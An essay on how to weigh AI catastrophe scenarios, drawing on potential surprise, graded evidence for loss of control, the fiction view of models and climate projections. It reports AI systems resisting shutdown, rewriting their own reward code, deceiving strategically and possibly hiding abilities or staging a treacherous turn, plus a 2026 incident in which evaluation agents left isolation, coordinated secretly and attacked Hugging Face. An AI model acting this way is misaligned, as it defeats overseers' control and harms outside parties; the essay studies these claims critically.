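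Potential surprise and probability follow different rules, so one can't simply be the other on a different scale. A very coarse probability does come close to potential surprise, though. Suppose an analyst records only the number of zeros right after the decimal point. Probabilities of 0.02 and 0.03 each have one zero, and so does their sum, 0.05, so combining the alternatives changes nothing, much as under Shackle's "or" rule. The "and" rule doesn't match in the same way. If the two events are instead independent, the probability of both is 0.0006, which has three zeros, while taking the larger degree would give one. Spohn is unconvinced for a different reason. There are many ways to represent uncertainty without probability, the "or" rule is unusually restrictive, and he finds little argument for why uncertainty should obey it.

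The choice of question affects what people imagine. In a 2025 randomised trial by Derbyshire and colleagues, participants in a scenario exercise gave less extreme values when asked for "extreme, yet still probable" ones than when asked for surprising ones. Derbyshire accepts that this wasn't a direct test of Shackle's theory. The result is a reason to ask planners about surprise, but it doesn't show whether their degrees of surprise are a good guide to what will happen.

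Plausibility adds more when it records how much knowledge supports a judgement. Suppose two analysts both put the chance that an agent deletes an archive at 5%. One has watched agents work on 10,000 copies of an archive, and the other has read a story about an agent deleting one. A week of testing could change the second analyst's estimate a great deal but would hardly affect the first's.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use the word in roughly this way in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They quote a definition of plausibility that combines likelihood with judgements about the supporting knowledge. They then leave out likelihood, because most experiments in the field don't give probabilities, and define plausibility by the quality of the evidence and the direction it points.

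### Grading the evidence for loss of control

The search for studies ended in August 2025, so the paper covers AI systems released up to the middle of that year. Loss of control here means that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The paper considers only cases in which the system resists human oversight and seeks power, though no one intended it to. It leaves out gradual loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer check them.

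Uuk and colleagues began with published threat models, including Carlsmith's and one by Dung, and drew from them eight properties that an AI system would need. They then chose 19 studies that test for one or more of these, which gave 25 pairs of a study and a property. For each pair they asked three questions:

- Does the test really measure the property? A model that recognises a test question may only have memorised it, for example.
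- Does the test cover the whole property or only a narrow part?
- Would the result hold outside the experiment, in real use?

Three of the authors separately answered each question with "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority answer was used. A study with any "insufficient" answer counts as speculative for that property. A study with at least two "reasonable" answers out of three, and no "insufficient", makes the property highly plausible or highly implausible, depending on its result. The remaining studies make it weakly plausible or weakly implausible. The overall judgement on each property depends on the balance of its studies.

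| Property | Meaning | Results | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Makes and carries out plans by itself | 3 for | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Creates and maintains copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursues a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 for | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changes people's minds | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
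| Reward hacking | Exploits flaws in how its training scores it | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resists being shut down | 2 for | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knows what it is and what situation it is in | 3 for, 3 against | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | Creates false beliefs to get some result | 6 for, 1 against | Weakly plausible |

One of the two studies of self-preservation had a striking result but was graded "proceed with caution" on all three questions. Lynch and colleagues put 16 major models into invented crises in which someone was about to shut them down, and models acted to prevent it. But the scenarios made harmful action the only way for a model to keep pursuing its goal, so the models may have been solving the immediate problem without having any wider tendency to preserve themselves.

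To study reward hacking, Denison and colleagues trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat in. Some models then rewrote the code that computed their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials in new environments, but further training against cheating didn't eliminate it. It is still unclear whether models would do this without training designed to lead up to it.

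Strategic deception has the broadest support, and it stays weakly plausible even if a stricter judge gives the studies lower ratings. But in most of those studies, the researchers told the model to pursue a goal at all costs or steered it strongly in some other way. Situational awareness has the most disputed evidence. Phuong and colleagues found that models failed their tests for it, and this evidence against the property received the only "highly" rating among the 25 assessments. The verdict on situational awareness could range from highly implausible with a strict judge to weakly plausible with a lenient one.

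These labels are fairly coarse. About 79% of the ratings were "proceed with caution", so the method does little to separate better studies from worse ones. All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores. One common statistic that corrects for chance agreement rates this as only fair (0.24), although a statistic designed for such lopsided ratings gives 0.67. The label "speculative" also has more than one meaning. For autonomous replication, it means that two fairly well-designed studies disagree. Goal misgeneralisation gets the better label of "weakly plausible" from a single study, which Uuk and colleagues suspect may have recorded random or inconsistent behaviour. A second study of equal quality with the opposite result would lower it to "speculative", even though researchers would then know more.

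No study received a grade of "reasonable" for how well its results would hold in real use. Better experiments can raise this grade for some properties, and some steps in threat models can be tested directly, as when researchers tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. But nobody can responsibly let a system escape to find out whether it would copy itself across the internet. The grades for the most dangerous properties may therefore stay low whether or not the danger is real.

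### Why there is no combined estimate

Uuk and colleagues decline to combine the eight judgements into an estimate for loss of control. The threat models treat the properties as necessary, but nobody has shown that a system with all eight would escape control, and no tested model describes how the properties interact. For example, deception may depend on situational awareness, since a system has to recognise a test before it can deliberately cheat on it. Some mathematical results describe when seeking power is an agent's best strategy, but it is disputed whether we can learn anything about extinction from formal models.

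This caution is sensible, but the paper still describes loss of control as "weakly plausible" overall. Uuk and colleagues explain that the phrase summarises the evidence across the eight properties, none of which is judged more than weakly plausible. But if all eight are necessary, the least plausible one should matter most. Under Shackle's rules, the whole is at least as surprising as its most surprising part, and one of these properties is weakly implausible. Applied strictly, the rules would make loss of control weakly implausible too, at least for the systems in these studies.

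There are two ways to avoid this conclusion. First, the properties may make loss of control easier without all being necessary. Persuasion is probably not necessary, since an agent that can copy itself to another computer may not need to persuade anyone. Second, the verdict on situational awareness may well be out of date, since the systems are old and the verdict changes easily. Either way, the eight separate judgements are more informative than the summary.

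### What the Hugging Face incident confirms

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were the likely attackers and moved to contain them. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, also published its own investigation in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

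The incident confirms that the first two steps of the health-service threat model can happen in the real world. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them, so the attack came from the task they had been given and required no hostility to people. The target was a real company, which also partly answers the usual complaint about laboratory studies.

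Whether the incident supports the third step depends on what "in time" means. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. That would have been soon enough for a health service that keeps backups for thirty days, but not for one that keeps them for three. As for the fourth step, OpenAI could still act against its agents, so the incident doesn't show that an AI system can keep people from regaining control, or that it can do permanent harm on a large scale.

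The break-in is strong evidence that agents can leave their scope, but weak evidence about how often they do. To estimate a rate, an analyst would also need to know how many comparable evaluations ended without trouble. These agents were being tested on hacking, which makes them a poor sample of agents that sort hospital files.

The news affects the two ways of combining steps differently. Suppose an analyst thinks the incident does carry over to health services. If she uses potential surprise, she lowers the first two steps from 1 and 2 to zero, but the whole story still has a surprise of 6 because the fourth step is unchanged. If she uses probabilities, she might raise the first two steps from 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.6, which raises the probability of the whole story from 1.2% to about 2.9%. With potential surprise, she stays focused on the step that still lacks evidence. But the probability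 of the story has more than doubled, which is a good reason to spend more on guarding against it.

For loss of control, the incident bears most directly on agency and perhaps on reward hacking, given the agents' interest in the scoring. It also involved large numbers of agents working together, which isn't one of the eight properties. An analyst who grades each property separately can easily miss a danger that depends on how many systems are involved and what they do together.

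### Can evidence count against a doom argument?

Sceptics question the quality of particular experiments, but their deeper suspicion is that people who expect catastrophe would accept evidence for it and explain away evidence against it. Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* examines one form of this in Nick Bostrom's work. Critics of Bostrom had proposed keeping an advanced AI in a closed environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well in many tests. Bostrom answered with the "treacherous turn", in which a hostile system would behave well while it was weak and show its real goals only once people could no longer stop it.

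Danaher compares this with an argument about God. Some philosophers hold that pointless suffering is evidence against a good and all-powerful God. Sceptical theists reply that seemingly pointless suffering may serve a purpose humans can't understand. In both debates, believers appeal to a mind far greater than ours to argue that we can't infer how things are from how they seem.

Danaher's criticism is narrower than the sceptics'. He questions only the claim that good behaviour in tests doesn't count as evidence of safety, and he says that there are still legitimate worries about AI. But he thinks the claim has far-reaching consequences. Bostrom also allows that a system might hide its abilities and fail tests on purpose. If so, a dangerous system could already exist. Danaher's examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson.

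One response is that the argument is absurd. Nobody can prove that the sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it always has, yet we rightly rely on it, and engineers could rely on careful testing in the same way. The other response is to accept the argument in full, in which case people should be far more worried than Bostrom is and probably stop all AI research. Danaher sees some merit in both responses, but his more lasting point is that people on all sides need a standard for deciding which mere possibilities deserve attention.

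How strongly a passed test indicates that a system is safe depends on how well an unsafe system can pretend. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system is unsafe, and a safe system always passes. If an unsafe system would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the system is unsafe to about 17%. If an unsafe system is good at pretending and would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to about 49%, so it is nearly useless as evidence of safety. A failure would still be conclusive. Researchers can separately investigate how well the system can pretend.

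Two of the eight properties, situational awareness and strategic deception, are the abilities that a treacherous turn requires. Phuong and colleagues' negative results on both are evidence that the models they tested could not have carried one out. Someone could always reply that those models were hiding their abilities, but that claim needs its own evidence, and the two studies of deliberate underperformance in the assessment both counted as speculative. So the treacherous turn makes one kind of evidence weaker as AI systems become more capable, but some evidence can still count against the argument.

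The proposal Bostrom was answering also has a weakness, because it assumes that testing is safe. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, from an environment that was supposed to isolate them. Once people found this behaviour, they could easily recognise it as misbehaviour. This doesn't fit a simple version of the treacherous turn, in which a system shows no warning signs until it is too late, although a less capable system might well give itself away where a more capable one would not.

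A version of the sceptics' complaint applies to Uuk and colleagues. They write that weak findings in present systems do not disconfirm the theoretical arguments for loss of control, because the dangerous behaviour may appear only at higher levels of ability. That may be true, but people could say it after every negative result. Proponents can answer this by stating in advance which result, at which level of ability, would count against the argument. For example, a researcher might predict that models able to do a month of a programmer's work will try to avoid shutdown without prompting, and agree to count it against the argument if they don't.

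Other critics think people read too much into the evidence. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 papers and found bold claims with little support. Summerfield and colleagues, whom Uuk and colleagues cite, compare research on AI "scheming" with studies in the 1970s that claimed to have taught language to apes. Researchers then were too ready to see human abilities in the animals' behaviour, and their experiments lacked proper controls. The grades for the eight properties partly support these critics. No property earned better than "weakly plausible", even though Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favours dramatic results.

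Thin support for a claim isn't evidence that it is false. A low grade may mean that researchers ran good tests and found nothing, or that nobody could run a good test. Uuk and colleagues add that where the harm could be irreversible, weak evidence is a reason to look for better evidence through independent testing and incident reporting. They admit that no society can guard against every imagined risk, and they want to use plausibility to help choose among them. For now it helps only a little, because six of the eight properties have the same grade.

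## Scenarios as models to be imagined

Probabilities, degrees of surprise and graded evidence all measure how far people should believe a scenario. Under the model standard, a reader works out what holds within the scenario before she asks how far to believe it. What she imagines can be correct or mistaken, because imagining can follow rules, as the philosopher Kendall Walton described in 1990. He was writing about art, and philosophers of science have since applied his theory to models in physics and to climate scenarios.

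### Tree stumps that count as bears

Some children playing in a wood agree that every tree stump is a bear. Walton calls the stumps props and the agreement a principle of generation, a rule that connects a prop with what the players should imagine. If a clearing has five stumps, there are five bears in the game, and a child who counts only four has made a mistake that the others can correct. It is a "fictional truth" that there are five bears, meaning that it is true only within the game.

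In the game, a stump behind a bush is a bear even if nobody has seen it yet, so the children can discover bears. They can also think there is a bear where there isn't one. Frigg (2010), in *Fiction in Science*, describes a player who mistakes a mole heap for a stump and says it is a bear. The heap led him to imagine a bear, but the rule doesn't cover mole heaps, so there is no bear there.

Some fictional truths have to be inferred from others. If the children also assume that bears in the game are like real ones, then the five bears are dangerous, although nobody agreed that stumps were dangerous. Walton calls it a primary truth that there are five bears and an implied truth that they are dangerous. Readers of novels often infer implied truths. In *Changing Places*, Morris Zapp sets out to write everything that anyone could say about Jane Austen. The reader gathers that he is arrogant and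 will never finish, though the novel doesn't state either.

The children made up their rule on the spot and may drop it tomorrow. Other rules are stable and widely known, and Walton calls games with such rules authorised. In medieval Europe, for example, people knew that a painted woman dressed in blue and white represented the Virgin Mary.

### An imaginary sun and earth

Frigg applies this to Newton's model of the earth's orbit. A physicist describes two perfect spheres with evenly distributed mass, one of them far heavier than the other. The heavy sphere stays still, and nothing acts on the light one except the gravity between the two. This isn't a true description of the sun and the earth, and physicists don't offer it as one. The force between the spheres is

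F = G × m(earth) × m(sun) / r²

where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. By Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. Dividing by the earth's mass gives its acceleration towards the sun:

a = G × m(sun) / r²

Several kinds of path satisfy this equation, including open curves on which the earth would pass the sun once and never return. The physicist adds the condition that the motion repeats, which leaves only ellipses.

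In Walton's terms, the physicist's description is the prop. The two spheres and the gravity between them are primary truths, because the description states them. The ellipse is an implied truth, and Newton's laws are the principles that lead to it. Someone who says the earth in the model follows a parabola is wrong in the same way as the child who counted four bears, even though the spheres don't exist either. To learn about the real earth, the physicist also needs what Frigg calls a key, a rule for translating what holds in the model into a claim about its target.

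Frigg calls this the fiction view of models. He means only that people should imagine what a model describes, whether or not it is accurate. A historical novel can be full of accurate facts and still be fiction in this sense, and a news report doesn't become fiction by being mistaken.

Philosophers disagree about what the physicist imagines. Frigg and Nguyen (2016) argue in *The fiction view of models reloaded* that it is a separate, imaginary system. Adam Toon and Arnon Levy think it is the real earth, which the physicist imagines as a perfect sphere. In *Models, Fiction and the Imagination*, Levy illustrates this with an example of Walton's, in which someone explains that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The listener learns something about Italy by imagining the real country as a boot. Administrators could read the health-service story this way by imagining the agent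 at work in their own hospital. The approach is harder to apply to a story about superintelligence, because there is no real superintelligence for the reader to imagine differently. Levy lists the lack of a real target among the standard objections to his view and regards the matter as unsettled.

### Climate scenarios as props

The IPCC distinguishes predictions from projections, which are climate models' results for a chosen scenario. In *Scenarios as tools of the scientific imagination*, Poznic and Hillerbrand use Walton's theory to explain the difference. They argue that people should believe a prediction but only make-believe a projection.

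Poznic and Hillerbrand's main example is a scenario called RCP4.5. It gives the concentrations of greenhouse gases, among other things, over the whole century. The 4.5 in its name is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that the atmosphere traps by 2100. They treat the scenario as the prop. The principles of generation include the laws of thermodynamics and fluid dynamics, along with knowledge about clouds, atmospheric chemistry and processes too small to show up on a climate model's grid. The temperatures that researchers calculate from the scenario and these principles are implied truths. Poznic and Hillerbrand don't say whether the climate model itself is a fiction, whereas Frigg treats the description of the model as the prop.

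The IPCC's fifth assessment report stated with high confidence that, under RCP4.5, warming by the end of the century is "more likely than not" to exceed 2°C above the 1850 to 1900 average and unlikely to exceed 4°C. Under RCP8.5, a scenario with much higher greenhouse gas concentrations, warming is about as likely as not to exceed 4°C. Although nobody can believe both statements about 4°C outright, a researcher can accept each one within its own scenario, just as a stump can be a bear in one game and an elephant in the next.

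The probabilities in these statements also hold only within a scenario. Calculating an overall probability of exceeding 2°C would require estimating how likely each emissions path is, which the IPCC declined to do.

Poznic and Hillerbrand contrast the projections with the panel's finding that it is "extremely likely" that human activity caused more than half of the rise in average surface temperature between 1951 and 2010. Researchers used models to reach this conclusion too, but it doesn't depend on any emissions scenario, so Poznic and Hillerbrand say that people should simply believe it. They also treat the two cases differently because the projections come with a qualitative rating of confidence and the finding about the past doesn't. This reason is weaker, because such a rating describes the quality of the evidence, and the IPCC could just as well attach one to a claim about the past.

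Weather forecasts depend on inputs too, but Poznic and Hillerbrand argue that they aren't make-believe in the way scenarios are, because forecasters start from initial conditions they have measured, such as today's temperatures and winds. A scenario covers what people will do over a century, which depends on political decisions and which nobody can measure. Scenarios also come in sets, and researchers learn from them mainly by comparing results across a set.

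### Is a projection simply an "if" claim?

We can read the IPCC's statement more simply, as a conditional claim that if concentrations follow RCP4.5, warming will more likely than not exceed 2°C. A climate scientist believes the whole claim, and believing it seems to involve no make-believe.

Poznic and Hillerbrand come close to this reading. They write that the result holds "conditional on" RCP4.5 and that nobody should believe it unconditionally. This shows that a reader shouldn't believe the second half of the sentence by itself, but it doesn't show that she shouldn't believe the whole. The conditional reading also makes better sense of the panel's "high confidence", since it would be odd to have high confidence in something one is only imagining, but not in a conditional claim. If concentrations turn out close to RCP4.5, people can check the claim against the temperatures.

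One reply is that the two readings are compatible. Levy distinguishes a rich sense of imagining, in which people picture something in the mind's eye, from a thin sense, in which they consider something without assuming that it is true. Anyone who reasons from an "if" imagines in the thin sense. So a scientist might make-believe the scenario to work out what follows, and then believe the resulting conditional. But Levy also reports a worry that if imagining is only this thin kind, a theory of models based on imagination loses much of its interest.

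Walton's theory is more useful when the scenario is a story. "If everything in this story happens, then the records are lost" is trivially true, because the loss of the records is part of the story. To get an informative conditional, a reader has to separate what the author stated from what follows from it, which Walton calls primary and implied truths. The primary truths go after the "if" and the implied truths after the "then". The conditional is only as credible as the principles used to infer the implied truths from the primary ones.

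The conditional reading therefore better explains what a reader should end up believing. The make-believe account is more useful for describing how she reaches that belief and where she might go wrong.

### The health-service story as a prop

In the health-service story, the prop is the text. Its primary truths include the deletion of the old records, the backups kept for thirty days, and the forty days before anybody looks. If the author didn't mention that the records were gone for good, a reader could still work it out. The last backup containing them dates from just before the deletion and expires after about thirty days, so by day forty there is nothing left to restore.

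Someone who imagines a technician recovering the files on day forty has the right prop but has misapplied the rules, like the child who counts four bears. Someone who imagines that the agent hated the patients, or was covering its tracks, has made the mole-heap mistake. Neither the text nor any rule about how such stories work supports that idea, which she may have got from films about murderous computers.

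Writers sometimes make it hard to tell which sentences readers should believe and which they should only imagine. Ameel (2021), in *Fraught Fictionality in Narratives of Future Catastrophe*, studied invented stories inside factual books and reports. In 1979 the US Office of Technology Assessment published a study of the effects of nuclear war and attached a "work of fiction" about the city of Charlottesville, which it had commissioned to make the abstract analysis more concrete. The journalist Jeff Goodell opened a 2017 book on rising seas with a hurricane that hits Miami in 2037 and leaves a dead manatee in a hotel pool. He called this only one possible vision of the future, but also wrote that he wanted to tell a "true story" about the future. Presumably readers should only imagine the manatee but believe that the sea is rising. Much of the book is less clear-cut, and readers have to decide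 for themselves what to believe. AI scenario writers could make this easier by marking which statements they believe and which they made up for the story.

### Does AI risk have anything like physical laws?

The answer about day forty was easy because everyone who understands backups applies the same rule. Other questions about the story are harder.

| Question | Principle a reader might use | How firm it is |
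|---|---|---|
| Can anyone restore the records on day forty? | A backup system deletes each copy after thirty days. | Very firm, because it describes how the system works |
| Will anybody read the logs? | People neglect checks that bring them no reward. | A tendency, and one careful employee is an exception |
| Will the agent delete the old records? | An agent takes the cheapest route that its permissions allow. | Disputed, and it may vary from one system to the next |

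Computer science supplies some principles that are nearly as reliable as physical laws. For instance, software can run on any compatible machine, and a program can't read a properly encrypted file without the key. Claims about incentives, like those in economics, hold often enough to be useful but not always. The disputed steps in catastrophe scenarios usually depend on principles about how AI systems behave, few of which everybody accepts. The mathematical results on power-seeking concern idealised agents, and real agents may not follow their best strategy. Experiments reveal patterns in how particular models behave, but unlike the thermodynamics used in climate reports, those patterns may change with the next model.

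Readers might instead fill the gaps using one of two general rules that Walton discussed for ordinary fiction. Under the reality principle, a story's world is like the real one wherever the text allows. Under the mutual belief principle, it is as people in the author's community believe the real world to be. Neither rule helps much here. Under the reality principle, whether the agent would delete the records depends on how real agents behave, which is what is in dispute. Under the mutual belief principle, researchers who all expect AI systems to seek power will agree that the system in a story seeks power. They will be right about the story, but they will only have made explicit what they already believed.

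For Poznic and Hillerbrand, a game is authorised when its principles are stable and widely shared, and they use the IPCC's "high confidence" as a sign of this. But widely shared principles can be wrong. Weinert (2016), in *Hypothetical, not Fictional Worlds*, gives an example from ancient Greece. On Aristotle's theory of motion, a moving earth would cause violent winds from the east, buildings would crumble, and objects dropped from a tower would not fall straight down. Nobody observed any of this, so the Greeks concluded that the earth stands still. Their reasoning followed the accepted rules but reached a false conclusion because the theory of motion was false. Climate projections have authority because people have tested the physics behind them, and wide agreement among researchers is mostly a result of that testing.

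The authority of an AI scenario therefore varies from step to step. A reader who denies that the records are gone by day forty is mistaken, but one who thinks the agent would have asked an administrator before deleting anything is only disagreeing with the author's assumption. If the author states that assumption openly, the story supports the claim that if an agent takes the cheapest route its permissions allow, and old records cost more to store than duplicates, it will destroy an archive it has permission to change. Researchers can test how often real agents meet the first condition, and the graded studies of AI behaviour are an early attempt to do so.

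But if the author writes that the agent deletes the records without giving a principle from which this follows, the deletion is a primary truth. Readers can then learn from the story what would happen after a deletion, but not whether an agent would carry one out. Many catastrophe stories give no principle for the step that sceptics doubt most.

### Hypothetical or fictional?

Weinert thinks it is a mistake to compare models with fiction at all. The world of a model is hypothetical. A physicist describes the solar system *as if* it contained only certain bodies and forces, and she knows roughly what she has left out. She may draw the planets' orbits as circles because circles are easier to calculate. She knows this is nearly right for the earth, whose orbit has an eccentricity (a measure of departure from a circle) of about 0.017, and much less accurate for Mercury, whose eccentricity is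 about 0.206. If she needs more accuracy, she can use ellipses instead. But it makes little sense to ask how far Samuel Beckett's play *Happy Days*, in which a woman stuck in a mound of earth chats to her husband, deviates from reality.

Models also have to satisfy outside constraints, such as experimental results. J. J. Thomson pictured the atom as a ball of positive charge with electrons spread through it. Physicists gave up this model after Ernest Rutherford's team fired particles at gold foil and about 1 in 8,000 were deflected by more than 90 degrees. By contrast, critics don't reject Bertolt Brecht's play about Galileo for being unfair to the Catholic Church.

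Defenders of the fiction view can accept nearly all of this. Levy points out that fictional and factual are not opposites, since a novel can contain many truths and its author can even aim at truth. In *Seven myths about the fiction view of models*, Frigg and Nguyen reject as myths the claims that their view treats the products of science as falsehoods and that it is opposed to representation. Poznic and Hillerbrand add that they could state their conclusion without the word "fiction". The dispute with Weinert is therefore largely about terminology.

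His contrast is still useful for judging catastrophe scenarios, because many of them are closer to literature than the model of the sun and earth is. Weinert remarks that scientific models have no characters or plot, and a narrative about AI may have both. One test of such a narrative is whether an analyst can make it more realistic bit by bit, as with the orbits. The health-service story passes this test. An analyst could replace the thirty days with the backup schedules of actual hospitals, or have somebody read the logs once a week, and see whether the records are still lost. If an author can't make a change like this without ruining the plot, the outcome probably depends on the plot when it should depend on the principles.

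### Does the imagining explain anything?

Lehtinen (2024) raises a more basic objection in *Imagination and fiction in modelling; an epistemic critique*, arguing that props and rule-governed imagining play no part in how people learn from models. He asks us to picture a researcher at a conference who presents some assumptions and says that an interesting result follows if one combines them, in imagination, with well-known laws. The audience would not accept this and would want a proof, with the laws written down alongside the other assumptions. Once everything is written down, all that remains is to deduce the consequences, which Lehtinen does not count as imagination.

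The philosopher Michael Weisberg had earlier objected that if a model is whatever people imagine, different people will have different models. Defenders of the fiction view replied that the model depends on what people *should* imagine, given the prop and the principles, and that this is the same for everyone. Lehtinen thinks this reply creates a new problem, because a rule about what people should imagine doesn't guarantee that anybody has worked out what that is, and until somebody does, nobody knows what holds in the model. But if defenders go back to what people actually imagine, Weisberg's problem returns.

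One answer is that something can be true in a model before anybody knows it, just as a theorem can follow from a set of axioms before anybody has proved it. The philosopher Stacie Friend gives this answer for a well-known model of predators and prey. It is a reasonable account of what it is for something to be true in a model, but people still find out by proof, as Lehtinen maintains. Frigg and Nguyen have also written in one place that the description of a model includes a description of its principles. Lehtinen replies that this leaves nothing for the imagination to add.

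Lehtinen accepts that imagination matters earlier, when researchers think up a model, and later, when they explain it to others. But thinking up a model takes creative imagination, and rules that apply to a finished description can't guide someone who is still writing it.

Lehtinen's argument is a weaker objection to Poznic and Hillerbrand than to Frigg. In climate research a computer carries out the deductions, and Poznic and Hillerbrand are mainly concerned with the attitude people should take to the result. They can agree with Lehtinen about how researchers learn how much warming to expect under RCP4.5 and still hold that nobody should believe outright that this warming will happen.

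Written AI scenarios are in a weaker position than climate models or the models Lehtinen discusses, because they seldom come with anything like a proof. Lehtinen also points out that biology, economics and the social sciences often have no separate laws to add to a model. Economists who assume that people maximise their expected utility build this into the model from the start. An assumption about how an AI agent behaves is much the same. By Lehtinen's standard, an author who leaves readers to supply that assumption has not finished the model.

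He also describes how researchers compare versions of a model to find out which of its results to take seriously. In a 1980 model of international trade by the economist Paul Krugman, firms can't grow when two countries open their borders, so all the extra production has to come from new firms. Real firms do grow, and they can grow in Krugman's 1979 model, which is almost identical but uses a different formula for what consumers want. Both versions explain why countries trade similar goods with each other, so that explanation doesn't depend on the formula, and the fixed size of firms is a by-product of the 1980 formula.

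The same method works on the health-service story. In one version, the agent goes beyond its task and deletes the old records. In another, it stays within its task and deletes them by following an administrator's badly written rule about which files to keep. In both, nobody checks the archive until day forty, and the records can't be recovered. In a third version, the agent goes beyond its task, as in the first, but somebody checks the archive on day ten and restores everything. Once the records are deleted, whether the loss is permanent depends on the backups and how soon somebody checks, not on why the agent deleted them. A reader can accept this result without taking a view on whether AI systems seek power.

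## From an imagined catastrophe to a claim about the world

Any reader of the health-service story can work out that the records are permanently lost by day forty. Learning something about a real hospital from the story takes a further step, and philosophers disagree about how that step works.

### Keys, partial truths and conditionals

Frigg and Nguyen argue that the modeller needs a key. On a map with a scale of 1:25,000, for example, four centimetres stand for a kilometre. In a key for the health-service story, the thirty days might stand for how long a hospital keeps its backups, and the forty days for the longest it goes without checking its archive. An auditor can then check the resulting claim that a hospital can lose deleted records for good if it goes longer without checking its archive than it keeps its backups.

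Scenario authors seldom write down a key, and some arguments about their stories are really about which key to use. In Bostrom's thought experiment, the paperclips could stand for paperclips or for any goal that people specify carelessly. Someone who takes them literally will object that nobody would want so many paperclips, which is true but misses the point. Godfrey-Smith (2019), in *Models, Fictions, and Conditionals*, thinks that models generally don't come with an interpretation attached. Game theory, for example, went from economics to biology and back, and the players in a game can stand for firms or animals.

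Levy thinks a model is an inaccurate description of the real system, and he looks for the part of the description that is true. His example, which uses an outdated count, is the sentence "The number of planets in the solar system is nine". Someone who believes that numbers don't exist can still accept the part about the solar system and leave out the part about numbers. Similarly, a reader of the health-service story could leave out the agent, the doctor and the missing scan, and keep the claim that an expired backup can't restore anything.

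She can do this because she already knows how backups work. But nobody knows which parts to subtract from a story about a superintelligent system, and that is much of what readers hoped to learn from it.

Godfrey-Smith relies on conditionals and approximation instead. No real object is an ideal pendulum, but many come close, and small departures from the ideal make little difference to how they swing. Applied to a hospital, his reasoning has five steps:

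1. If a hospital keeps backups for thirty days and checks its archive every forty, records that an agent deletes just after a check are gone for good.
2. If a hospital is roughly like that, most records that an agent deletes just after a check are gone for good.
3. So either this hospital is not roughly like that, or it would lose most such records.
4. An auditor finds that it keeps backups for twenty-eight days and checks every six weeks, so it is roughly like that.
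5. It would therefore lose most such records.

The second step doesn't follow logically from the first, as Godfrey-Smith admits. His counterexample is a credit card number, which is useless if it is only nearly right. The hospital resembles the pendulum only because there are ten days to spare. If the hospital checked every thirty-one days, a difference of a day or two could decide whether it lost everything or nothing. Catastrophe scenarios often have thresholds like this, such as whether people notice in time or whether containment holds, so a scenario with nearly accurate assumptions can still be entirely wrong about the outcome.

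Comparing several versions of a story can help, as Lehtinen describes for models, because the real system may fall within the range the versions cover. But the versions have to differ in the assumptions that matter. Ten stories in which the agent always takes the easiest route, for example, don't show how an agent would behave if it didn't.

Even a good conditional may have exceptions. If you put seven marbles on a table and add five, there will normally be twelve, but one might roll off. Similarly, an IT manager might have a forgotten copy of the archive at home. Godfrey-Smith suggests that such conditionals may be better or worse without being strictly true or false.

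People can also reason from a condition they think is impossible. The standard philosophical theory has trouble explaining this, because it makes every conditional with an impossible condition trivially true. If superintelligence were impossible in the strongest sense, "if somebody built one, it would kill everyone" and "if somebody built one, it would be harmless" would both be true. Iranzo-Ribera (2022), in *Scientific counterfactuals as make-believe*, cites an experiment by Stuart and colleagues, who gave biologists an equation for population growth that allows fractions of a rabbit. Most agreed that a population satisfying the equation would settle at the number its habitat can support, and denied that it would die out, whether or not they thought fractional rabbits were possible. This is only one study, but it suggests that sceptics and believers can discuss what a superintelligent system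 would do before they agree on whether anyone could build one.

### Imaginable, consistent with what we know, really possible

The most modest claim about a catastrophe is that it could happen, but "could" has several meanings. The weakest is only that somebody can imagine the catastrophe without an obvious contradiction. Philosophers of climate science have worked on stronger senses, because some of them think researchers don't know enough to assign probabilities to climate model predictions.

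Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, argues that when researchers can't get reliable probabilities, they still have to justify their claims about what is possible, including the worst case. He counts something as possible if it is logically consistent with everything we know. According to Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Betz doubts that climate models can show that something is possible in this sense, because they rely on assumptions that researchers know to be false.

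Katzav thinks this test is too demanding, since no study can check a prediction against everything we know. A common alternative is to call something possible if nothing we know rules it out, but that is too lenient. *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* gives the example of a six-year-old who wonders whether the child next door has hacked her offline Minecraft world while the computer was switched off. Nothing she knows rules this out, but only because she knows so little about hacking. An adult who took every possibility of this kind seriously could never make a decision.

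Katzav prefers to look for real possibilities. He counts something as a real possibility if nobody knows it to be false and circumstances like the actual ones could bring it about through laws or mechanisms like those at work in them. Anyone who claims that a catastrophe is a real possibility therefore has to show how it could happen.

Research on Antarctic ice shows how much work this can take. In 2016, DeConto and Pollard used a model to argue that Antarctica could add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100. In the model, floating ice shelves disappear and expose tall ice cliffs, which collapse and expose more cliffs behind them. Nobody had ruled this out, so it passed the lenient test, but other researchers still questioned whether it was possible. Earlier work had assumed that cliffs collapse once they are taller than about 90 metres. Clerc and colleagues calculated that if a shelf takes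 days or weeks to disappear, only cliffs taller than about 540 metres would collapse. This weakened the case that such a large rise was possible but didn't refute it, and in 2020 reviewers still considered the question open.

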